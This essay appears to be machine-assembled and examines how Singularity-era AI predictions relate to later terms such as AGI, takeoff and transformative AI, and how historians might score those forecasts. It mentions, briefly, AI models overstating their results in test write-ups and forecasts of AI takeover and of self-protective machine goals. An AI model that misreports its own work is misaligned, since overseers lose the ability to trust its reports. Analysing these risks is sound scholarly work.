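Gleiberman writes in a footnote that "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" replaced "the Singularity" to create distance from the "fringe rhetoric" of its early believers. Bostrom's complaint about the old word's "aura" suggests that she is partly right about the motive. But Good was using "intelligence explosion" long before Vinge wrote about the Singularity, so it is a poor example of a new term chosen to create that distance.

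### Seven movements and one ancestor

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, trace the religious and transhumanist content further back. In a 2024 paper they used the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe the Singularity is coming, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists belong to the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well.

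Gebru and Torres used texts by leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they concluded that the movements have "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They also found that the movements shared members, discriminatory attitudes and an eschatology in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, states on a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that eugenics is the root of much of the thinking that makes people want to build AGI.

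Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* arranges the paper's evidence as a timeline. Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley gave the name "transhumanism" to the idea that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The Extropy Institute followed in 1988 and the Singularity Institute in 2000. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind approached him for money after the 2010 Singularity Summit.

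The later links are the strongest, because they consist of named people, meetings and payments. The link to Julian Huxley is more doubtful. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the next writer to take up the term "transhuman" was Robert Ettinger, who promoted cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Ettinger's 1972 book doesn't cite Huxley, although it has several pages on his brother Aldous. Julian Huxley's essay was also about "techniques of spiritual development" and left out space travel and machinery. The shared word is therefore weak evidence that Ettinger got his ideas from him.

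Even a proven line of descent would not make the predictions wrong. Judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it is the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and researchers use both without accepting eugenics. Gebru and Torres can avoid the fallacy as long as they are explaining why people want to build AGI, since origins are relevant to motives. But a reader would commit it by using the history they give to decide whether a machine could design a better machine.

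Brennan accepts that the seven movements share assumptions, including that AI will do much to determine the future, but denies that they share a creed. A medieval peasant would think Republicans and Democrats very alike, because both believe in elections and the right to criticise leaders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen can look alike to an outsider in the same way, but Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay would lead to deaths. Gebru and Torres's label helps an outsider see what the two men take for granted, but not what either wants done. Brennan also points out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, so seeking a better future is not enough to make a movement a religion.

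### Heaven in a computer

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, compares predictions about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three main elements in early apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular books about robotics. His later work, including the 2019 introduction, adds more parallels.

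| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Evolution and technology will soon and inevitably overcome the body |
| God sets up a perfect new kingdom | Minds live in a virtual world |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
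| The dead rise | Computers recreate the dead as exact simulations |
| Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem | Technology makes Earth a paradise before machine intelligence sweeps through the universe |

However, this resemblance does not show that one set of ideas came from the other. People everywhere fear death, so two cultures could develop similar hopes independently. The parallel is also incomplete, because the Last Judgement, which separates the righteous from the wicked, has no obvious counterpart in Moravec or Kurzweil.

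*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) nevertheless makes the stronger claim that pervasive Jewish and Christian beliefs produced these ideas. It supports this claim with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to take part in sacred life. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and some people prayed to a golden automaton built in 1928. This is better evidence than the parallels, because it suggests that similar machines inspire different hopes in different religious settings. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so a single comparison can't show that religion caused the difference in hopes.

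The resemblance also leads Geraci to doubt the predictions. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones. He is arguing from a track record, so he doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. The argument's weakness is that most earlier prophets relied on revelation, while Moravec and Kurzweil pointed to progress in computing. The record is also biased for prophecies of extinction, since nobody would be left to note one that came true.

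His main examples predate the new vocabulary and fit it badly. Christiano's test of economic doublings, for example, involves no contempt for the body and no resurrection. Some critics close this gap by returning to the old word. *The AI Apocalypse*, a Social Science Research Council essay from February 2026, describes "AI doomers" as expecting great upheaval from "the arrival of the Singularity", although many of the researchers who worry most about AI stopped using that word years ago. In Collins's terms, the essay uses "Singularity" as an analysts' category.

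### Assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different views of history. Fisher and Severini call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, while weak ones consider it probable.

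Fisher and Severini trace both kinds of transformationalist to believers in the Singularity. By their account, Vinge gave three reasons to expect it: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition so fierce that nobody would hold back. Kurzweil went further and called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". Later writers found such language embarrassing, but Fisher and Severini doubt that they gave up the assumptions beneath it. Their example is *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman distances himself from the Singularity but has no doubt that exponential growth will continue. In their view, he avoids giving the universe a purpose only by giving technology a fate of its own.

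Anyone who makes a long-range forecast about AI has to take a position on three questions, whether openly or not:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
- How far back should forecasters look for trends, and how far ahead can they project them?
- Will new ideas arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress, at the same rate, or more slowly?

Depending on the answer to the last question, the result is what Fisher and Severini call a Singularity, a steady state or stagnation. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions. That claim is too strong for the last question, which closely resembles the dispute over returns to AI research, where better experiments could narrow the range of reasonable answers.

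Bostrom is an important case for Fisher and Severini because he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts instead. They suspect that the experts had absorbed the same ideas, in which case the surveys gave Singularity thinking "an air of scientific credibility". They also point out that only 31 per cent of the people invited to one survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by its creators.

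In Bostrom's figures, the median respondent from a conference on AGI gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Among the hundred most cited AI researchers, the median date for the same chance was 2050. The culture of the AGI conference might explain the ten-year difference, but the more conventional group also thought human-level AI could well arrive by mid-century. This evidence is limited because only 29 of the hundred replied, and researchers who took the question seriously were probably more willing to answer.

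Sceptics rely on views of history too. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he used such a curve to predict that the share of people using the internet would settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had warned that the prediction was only notional, but the case shows that forecasters who use an S-curve still have to guess where growth will stop.

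They also worry that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so. If governments and companies all think someone is bound to build it, each has a reason to get there first, and their race brings it about. This part of their argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the belief having a religious origin, since an executive who has never heard of Vinge could reason the same way.

### Seven elements in six texts

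Comparing six texts on seven elements of the old content can show how much of it survived the change of words. The elements are a rupture that ends the present age, inevitability, unknowability, immortality, uploading or merging minds, a cosmic future, and salvation or doom. The texts are Vinge's 1993 paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 definition and its accompanying forecast, Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", Karnofsky's 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century", and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. In the table, "in part" means that the text includes the element only briefly or in a weakened form.

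| Element | Vinge 1993 | Bostrom 2014 | Karnofsky 2016 | Christiano 2018 | Karnofsky 2021 | Altman 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |
| Inevitability | In part | In part | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Unknowability | Yes | No | No | No | In part | In part |
| Immortality | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uploading or merging | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | In part |
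| Cosmic future | In part | Yes | No | No | Yes | In part |
| Salvation or doom | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | In part |

These are judgements, and another reader might change several of them. Six texts can't represent a whole field, but among these six the religious and transhumanist content doesn't simply fade over time. Karnofsky's 2021 series has about as much of it as Vinge's paper, even though he wrote about "transformative AI". Altman's essay has "Singularity" in its title but much less of what Vinge meant by the word.

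The idea that the future would be unknowable came closest to disappearing. Bostrom spent much of his book predicting how superintelligent machines would behave. He argued, for example, that almost any final goal would give a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Christiano wrote about growth rates. Karnofsky called the long-run future "radically unfamiliar" but still described it at length. The change suits people who want to make AI safe, as Bostrom had pointed out in 1998.

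The idea of a break in history survived, though Christiano and Altman made the break more gradual. Bostrom wrote that controlling superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Christiano expected AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before anything more dramatic, but he also said an intelligence explosion seemed "very likely" to him. He accepted Good's basic idea and disputed only how the explosion would unfold. In Altman's version, "wonders become routine", so people may hardly notice the break.

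Claims of inevitability were always less absolute than critics suggest. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he described what people would see if it could not happen. Fisher and Severini present him as more certain than this. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is also conditional. It is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, provided that research doesn't effectively stop. In a 2018 interview that Gleiberman quotes, Bostrom said of superintelligent AI that "it will happen" unless a cataclysm destroys humanity first, which leaves out the possibility that people might choose to stop.

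Karnofsky replaced claims of inevitability with probabilities. In 2021, he gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. But he still argued that some great change was unavoidable. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Growth must therefore slow, stop or collapse at some point, perhaps after speeding up. This is a view of history in Fisher and Severini's sense, but it is based on arithmetic rather than destiny.

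Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drops the word "Singularity" but keeps several of the hopes that gave the word its techno-utopian reputation. Immortality and uploading are easy to miss in the book because some of his most striking remarks about them come in a late chapter on strategy. He writes there that a superintelligence could probably find ways to "indefinitely prolong the lives" of people who were still alive, or help them "shuffle off their mortal coils" by uploading their minds.

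Other authors put this material in separate works. Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" contains no cosmic future, but in another essay from the same year, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", he begins by supposing that AI systems "spread throughout the universe and achieve their goals" and asks when that would be a good outcome. In "What failure looks like", from 2019, he described two ways people might lose control of the future, one gradual and one sudden. In his 2025 essay, Altman predicts only that some people will probably decide to "plug in". He had written at length about people combining with machines in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", where he predicted that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants".

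Karnofsky's case is the clearest. In his 2016 text, he mentions the "potential risks" of AI and leaves the reasons for worrying about them to another post. Five years later he was writing about "digital people", computer simulations of human beings who would not have to age or die. He thought they might help create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that could be "a radical utopia, dystopia, or anything in between". He saw immortality as a danger as well as a hope, because a ruler who never aged might keep power permanently.

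This is hard to call concealment, since Karnofsky published the series under his own name on a public blog. Gleiberman could answer that newcomers usually read the milder texts first, and that colleagues at Open Philanthropy were already discussing the far future before 2016. But Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of transformative AI doesn't depend on digital people or on settling the galaxy. The claim in the title of his 2021 series requires something on that scale, because AI could meet the 2016 definition by changing the world only as much as the industrial revolution did.

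## May a historian restate old predictions in today's terms?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the runaway in intelligence would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far. A historian comparing him with present-day forecasters might write, "Vinge predicted a fast takeoff." Readers would understand this, but Bostrom and Christiano later gave "fast takeoff" incompatible definitions, and Vinge had neither in mind. Some historians think such restatements are wrong in principle, while others think nobody can write history without them.

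### What could Vinge have meant?

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner made the best-known case against restating old ideas in later terms. He argued that it is wrong to describe people as doing something if they could not have understood the description. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who contrasted a ruler's executive role with the people's role in making laws. Modern scholars argued about whether Marsilius believed in the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody proposed until about two centuries after his death. Skinner thought their dispute was meaningless because Marsilius could not have meant to take a side.

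Vinge was distinguishing "hard" from "soft" takeoffs by 1998, so he would probably have understood the word "takeoff" in the historian's sentence. But Skinner also warned against treating everything a person wrote as one consistent set of views. Scholars call John Locke a liberal because of opinions he held in his fifties, although he had defended a markedly authoritarian position as a young man. Vinge's words in 1998 are likewise weak evidence of what he meant in 1993.

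The adjective "fast" is harder to defend. Christiano defines it by the order of economic doublings, but Vinge gave no growth rates. Bostrom defines it as minutes to days. Vinge wrote that the change would "perhaps" come in the blink of an eye, but his firmer claim was only that it would outpace earlier revolutions. The industrial revolution lasted well over half a century, so a thirty-year takeoff could fit that claim and still be slow by Bostrom's definition.

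Skinner's argument protects forecasters from unfair blame as well as undeserved credit. He held that people cannot fail at something they never tried to do. Good did not say how fast the world economy would double, but that was not a failure, because he was not trying to forecast it.

Skinner's examples span centuries, while Good and Vinge wrote in modern English about questions people still discuss, and Vinge answered some of his critics himself. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticises Skinner's claim that thinkers of different periods share no lasting questions. Even if Skinner is right about Plato, the question of whether a machine could design a better machine has hardly changed since 1965. His objection therefore rules out some restatements of Good's and Vinge's predictions, but not all.

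### Histories that lead up to the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) criticised historians who praised revolutions as long as they had succeeded, and whose story of the past was "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". He named the habit after the Whigs, the English party whose historians described the past as steady progress towards parliamentary government.

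People often cite Butterfield against using modern words for old ideas, but *Whigs and Stories* (Jardine, 2003) points out that this complaint does not appear in Butterfield's book. Butterfield was worried about selection, because a historian of a long period has to leave most of it out and is tempted to leave out whatever did not lead to the present.

On this view, a historian can use the word "takeoff" without harm, but risks telling a story in which Good had a dim idea of takeoff, Vinge had a clearer one, and Bostrom and Christiano finally got it right. A historian telling that story would quote Vinge on speed but leave out his hopes for intelligence amplification and his account of what people would see if the Singularity was not coming.

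Fisher and Severini come close to restating an old prediction in today's terms when they name the American historian Henry Adams as an overlooked forerunner of believers in the Singularity. In 1904 Adams used the growth of coal extraction to argue for a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His argument did not depend on thinking machines, though the date makes him look prescient. Before giving him credit for the date, a historian should look for contemporaries who extended similar curves and arrived at other dates.

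In a 1944 lecture that Jardine quotes, Butterfield described an English soldier who got on with Americans only after he stopped thinking of them as cousins and started seeing them as foreigners. Butterfield thought this was the first step towards becoming a historian. Readers who think of Good as an early AI safety researcher may similarly overlook what was foreign about him, such as his suggestion that specially bred people might bring about the intelligence explosion.

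### Why translate at all?

Jardine thinks historians need later concepts to interpret and explain the past. Butterfield himself believed that historians could understand past people better than those people understood themselves, because historians can see unintended consequences and influences that people at the time did not notice.

Historians also have a practical reason to translate predictions. I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", Vinge "greater-than-human intelligence" and Karnofsky "transformative AI". Without a common term, nobody can say which of them was the boldest or most accurate.

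Translating a prediction into a stricter term also makes it harder for the forecaster to hide behind vague words, because the historian has to ask what would have counted as a failure. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to assess the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found that many were too imprecise to judge. A forecast with exact numbers can also be nearly impossible to refute. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that he believed the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". If we take that range literally, nobody can show that it was too optimistic until 2477. McCarthy may just have been admitting that he did not know, but a less honest forecaster could give such a wide range to avoid being proved wrong.

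### The same treatment for hits and misses

In his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, the sociologist David Bloor set out four requirements for the sociology of knowledge, quoted in the course notes *SOCI 325*. One is that sociologists should explain true beliefs as well as false ones. Another, the symmetry principle, is that "the same types of cause" should explain both. A historian would break this principle by attributing a failed forecast to its author's desire for funding and a successful one to insight. Both forecasters may have wanted funding and reasoned well from what they knew.

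A common objection to symmetry has little force when the principle is applied to forecasts. The objection is that true beliefs, unlike false ones, are sometimes caused by the facts that make them true. People usually believe it is raining, for example, because they can see the rain. But nothing that happened in 2026 could have caused Good to write anything in 1965. He and the people who disagreed with him had only the evidence of their own time.

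Bloor was writing about how to explain beliefs, so applying his principle to translation extends it. Here it requires scorers to interpret failed predictions as generously as successful ones. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading critic of early AI, often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser, who was impressed by the report, took this to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the time, because Dreyfus made that clear elsewhere in the text. This reading is fair, but anyone who accepts it should also read the AI optimists' boldest sentences in context, even though their predictions fared much worse.

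### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing predictions by people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to an article quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010). The questions included whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada.

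*Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes how he tested experts' predictions. Experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For economic growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, and above 3.25 per cent. Tetlock fixed the outcomes beforehand, so nobody had to decide years later what an expert had meant by "strong growth". On average, the experts did little better than random guessing.

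Tetlock also studied how experts reacted when they had been wrong, and described seven defences they used. Someone could use all seven to defend Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

| Defence | How someone might use it for Good |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | He assumed a serious effort to build the machine, and nobody made one |
| Something unexpected got in the way | Governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s |
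| It almost happened | One more good idea in the 1980s would have been enough |
| Only the timing was wrong | The machine is still coming |
| Nobody can predict such things | Research is so uncertain that one miss means nothing |
| It was the right mistake to make | An early warning is safer than a late one |
| The less likely outcome happened | He wrote only "more probable than not" |

Some of these defences can be sound. If Good gave his forecast a 60 per cent chance, for example, a single miss is weak evidence that he was overconfident. But people use these defences selectively. Experts who were right rarely volunteer that they were almost wrong or that they were lucky. A scorer who excuses a failed forecast because it nearly came true should therefore also check whether any successful forecast nearly failed.

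A historian who restates an old prediction in today's terms can defend it in an eighth way, by saying that the forecaster used the wrong word but meant something that did happen. The historian can do this even if the forecaster died long ago and never asked for a defence.

Revising a forecast before its date has passed is different from defending it afterwards. In 1962, Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1970, Muehlhauser found, he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. His first date was still eight years away, so this was an honest revision. A historian should score the two guesses separately, because otherwise a defender could choose whichever looks better.

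### Counting AI predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. This makes the predictions comparable but loses information. Good's 1959 range, for example, ran from about 13 to 30 years ahead, so its midpoint is nearly 22 years, although his central guess was 20. The single year also leaves out his condition that somebody would build the machine within a century.

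Armstrong and Sotala found that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that they most often predicted AI in 15 to 25 years. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset did not divide people into the two groups. The correction does not affect the common forecast of 15 to 25 years, but it shows why scorers should publish their coding, since Grace could not have spotted this clue without the data.

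The dataset also appears to count a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists as one prediction. Of the respondents, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. If the dataset had counted each answer separately, it would have added about 28 predictions of more than 50 years to the 95 predictions, and the early field would have looked much more cautious.

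For his 2016 Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists in narrow fields. The collection of forecasts he used included only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, from 1971 to 1992. Restating the excitement of the 1980s as a failed forecast of AGI would therefore blame most of the people involved for a prediction they did not make.

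Muehlhauser also warned that published predictions are a poor sample of opinion. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from a single series of interviews. He lists another 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75. The 29 is probably a percentage, since he also says that the first three groups make up about 70 per cent. That would leave 19 other forecasts.

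Contractors working with MIRI compiled the original collection, and they might have found different forecasts if they had known different people. Most early publications on AI gave no forecast. Muehlhauser thought sceptics may have been less likely to write about timing. If so, counting published forecasts makes the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

### A scoring procedure

These mistakes suggest a procedure with five steps:

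1. Fix the original wording, including the date, the stated confidence and the surrounding passage.
2. List the separate claims it contains.
3. State the rule for translating them before looking at the outcome.
4. Apply the rule to hits and misses alike.
5. Report the verdict in the original words and in the new ones.

The order of the first three steps matters. Ahlskog, a philosopher of history, argues that historians have to understand people's actions from their own point of view before describing them in hindsight. Otherwise the new term influences which parts of the old text the historian notices.

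The first step also includes checking that the forecaster really made the prediction. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied making a forecast that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970, and Muehlhauser notes that the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes feats far beyond the abilities of the robot it was about. Life quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The machine would reach "genius level" a few months later, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". This quotation is unusually easy to restate as a forecast of takeoff speed, since it fits Bostrom's moderate category.

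Step three is difficult for anyone who scores old predictions today, because the scorer usually knows what happened. Taking the rule from a published definition helps, since the scorer cannot then adjust it to favour particular predictions. Having a second person apply the rule independently also helps. Levermore (2023) compared experts' 2016 forecasts of AI milestones with later progress, and acknowledged that he had used his own judgement to decide whether AI had reached each milestone. A second grader would have shown how much the results depended on him.

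### An example from 1960

In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this as an example of early hype. In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon also expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He thought they would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

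Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can do a firm's accounts in one hour and mend its roof in four, while a worker needs 100 hours for the accounts and eight for the roof. If machine time is scarce, the firm should use the machine for the accounts and the worker for the roof. Simon's list of human jobs is therefore compatible with a literal reading of "any work".

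A historian can translate Simon's forecast with Karnofsky's jobs test, using 1960 in place of 2016. The translation keeps the forecaster's deadline and drops any condition the forecaster did not mention. Karnofsky's test requires machines to work at roughly the cost of human labour, but Simon's sentence does not mention cost, so his forecast passes if, by 1980, machines could do unaided the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 1960.

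| Wording | Verdict on Simon |
|---|---|
| His own claim about what machines could do | Wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do most human work, let alone all of it |
| His own claim about which jobs people would keep | Right, but people kept most other jobs too |
| Transformative AI, by the jobs test | Wrong, even though the test requires only most jobs instead of all work |
| Takeoff speed | No verdict, because he gave a deadline for an ability and no length for the transition |

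Restating Simon's main claim in today's terms does not make it correct. His claim about jobs came true, but this only weakly supports his reasoning, because it would also have come true if AI had made no progress.

The fourth step is to apply the same treatment to a forecast that seems to have succeeded. Also in 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a close partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. Under the rule, he gets no credit for predicting transformative AI, even though today's AI assistants may seem to fit his forecast, because the jobs test requires machines to work unaided and he was forecasting machines that worked with people.

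In his own terms, he was right about the partnership. He was much less definite about how long it would last before machines could do much of the thinking alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that this would not happen before 1980, and allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Counting from 1965, the partnership could end anywhere from 1975 to 2465, so he deserves very little credit for this part of his forecast even if it turns out to be right.

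## Which old predictions look right or wrong under each vocabulary?

Simon's forecast failed, whether judged by his own wording or by Karnofsky's. The forecasts by Good, Vinge and their successors are harder to judge, because many of the deadlines haven't passed and some of the claims are about a machine that nobody has built. The table scores these forecasts as of 5 December 2026, along with a world population forecast as a control.

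The scoring rules come from published definitions. A dated forecast counts as right about takeoff if AI went from minor to overwhelming influence by the forecaster's deadline. Claims about speed must fit Bostrom's time bands or Christiano's order of doublings. A forecast counts as right about transformative AI if, by its deadline, AI could do most of the full-time jobs that existed when the forecaster wrote, unaided and at roughly human cost. "Open" means the deadline is still ahead or the event has not happened yet. "No verdict" means the forecaster made no claim of the kind the term covers.

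| Prediction | In its own words | As a claim about takeoff | As a claim about transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion | Open | Open | No verdict |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: the technological means to create it within thirty years | Open | Wrong | Wrong |
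| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open | Open | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: a change faster than any earlier technical revolution | Open | Open | No verdict |
| Vinge, 1993: machines take over more and more demanding work | Right so far | Right, as an early stage | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI around 2029 | Open | Open | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity in 2045 | Open | Open | Open |
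| Karnofsky, 2016: at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Open | No verdict | Open |
| Christiano, 2018: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Open | Open | No verdict |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: ordinary growth until an abrupt end | Open | Open | No verdict |
| Yudkowsky against Christiano: olympiad gold by 2025, at 16 per cent against 8 | Yudkowsky did better | Weak evidence for a hard takeoff | Some evidence for an earlier date |
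| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960: infinite population on 13 November 2026 | Wrong | No verdict | No verdict |

### The evidence in December 2026

The best evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (discussed in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In late November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation, five hours apart. Bauschard (2026) lists the November results in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* and suggests that the Singularity may begin with weeks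 like that one.

Good's machine had to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. Vinge's standard was just as broad when he returned to the subject for a conference in 2010, writing in *The Technological Singularity* of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had stood for 35 years. AI has clearly done something that people had not managed, but the proof is evidence about only one of those dimensions.

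The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but Good's argument requires machines that are better than people at design. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

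One training method is a small sample, and opinion has since moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says a METR report led many people to revise their forecasts in November. Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close and AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These opinions are informed, but they can't show that any earlier forecast was right.

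Economic growth is far below any takeoff threshold. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November report by Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that rate, output doubles in about sixteen and a half years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and Cotra's threshold for transformative AI requires about 32 per cent. Some of this growth came from companies investing in AI, which raises output before the new machines do any useful work.

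Output per hour is a better guide to whether machines are making workers more productive. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. The figures cover only the US, but most of the leading AI companies are based there, so a large effect would probably show up there early.

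In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) explains how AI could be brilliant at some tasks and still have little effect on growth. He asks how much more computation people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, they spend the same amount, and computing's share of the economy doesn't change. He writes that this has been roughly true for decades. He sees two possible futures, one in which superintelligent agents grow so fast that AI takes over the economy, and another in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others largely unaffected. In late November he found the second slightly more plausible, though he thought nobody could be sure.

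### Wrong under every wording

Good's predicted date was wrong under all three vocabularies, though he thought the event only "more probable than not" by then. At the end of 2000, no machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, AI had only a minor influence on the world, and machines could not do most of the jobs that people had held in 1965.

Vinge's belief that someone would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years was also wrong. The thirty years ended in March 2023. By then AI could write fluent text and short programs, but it was not superhuman in all areas, had not transformed the economy, and could not do most jobs unaided.

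The control is a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in November 1960. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of population over roughly two thousand years. If t is the date in years, the curve is

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, so the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is nearly 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

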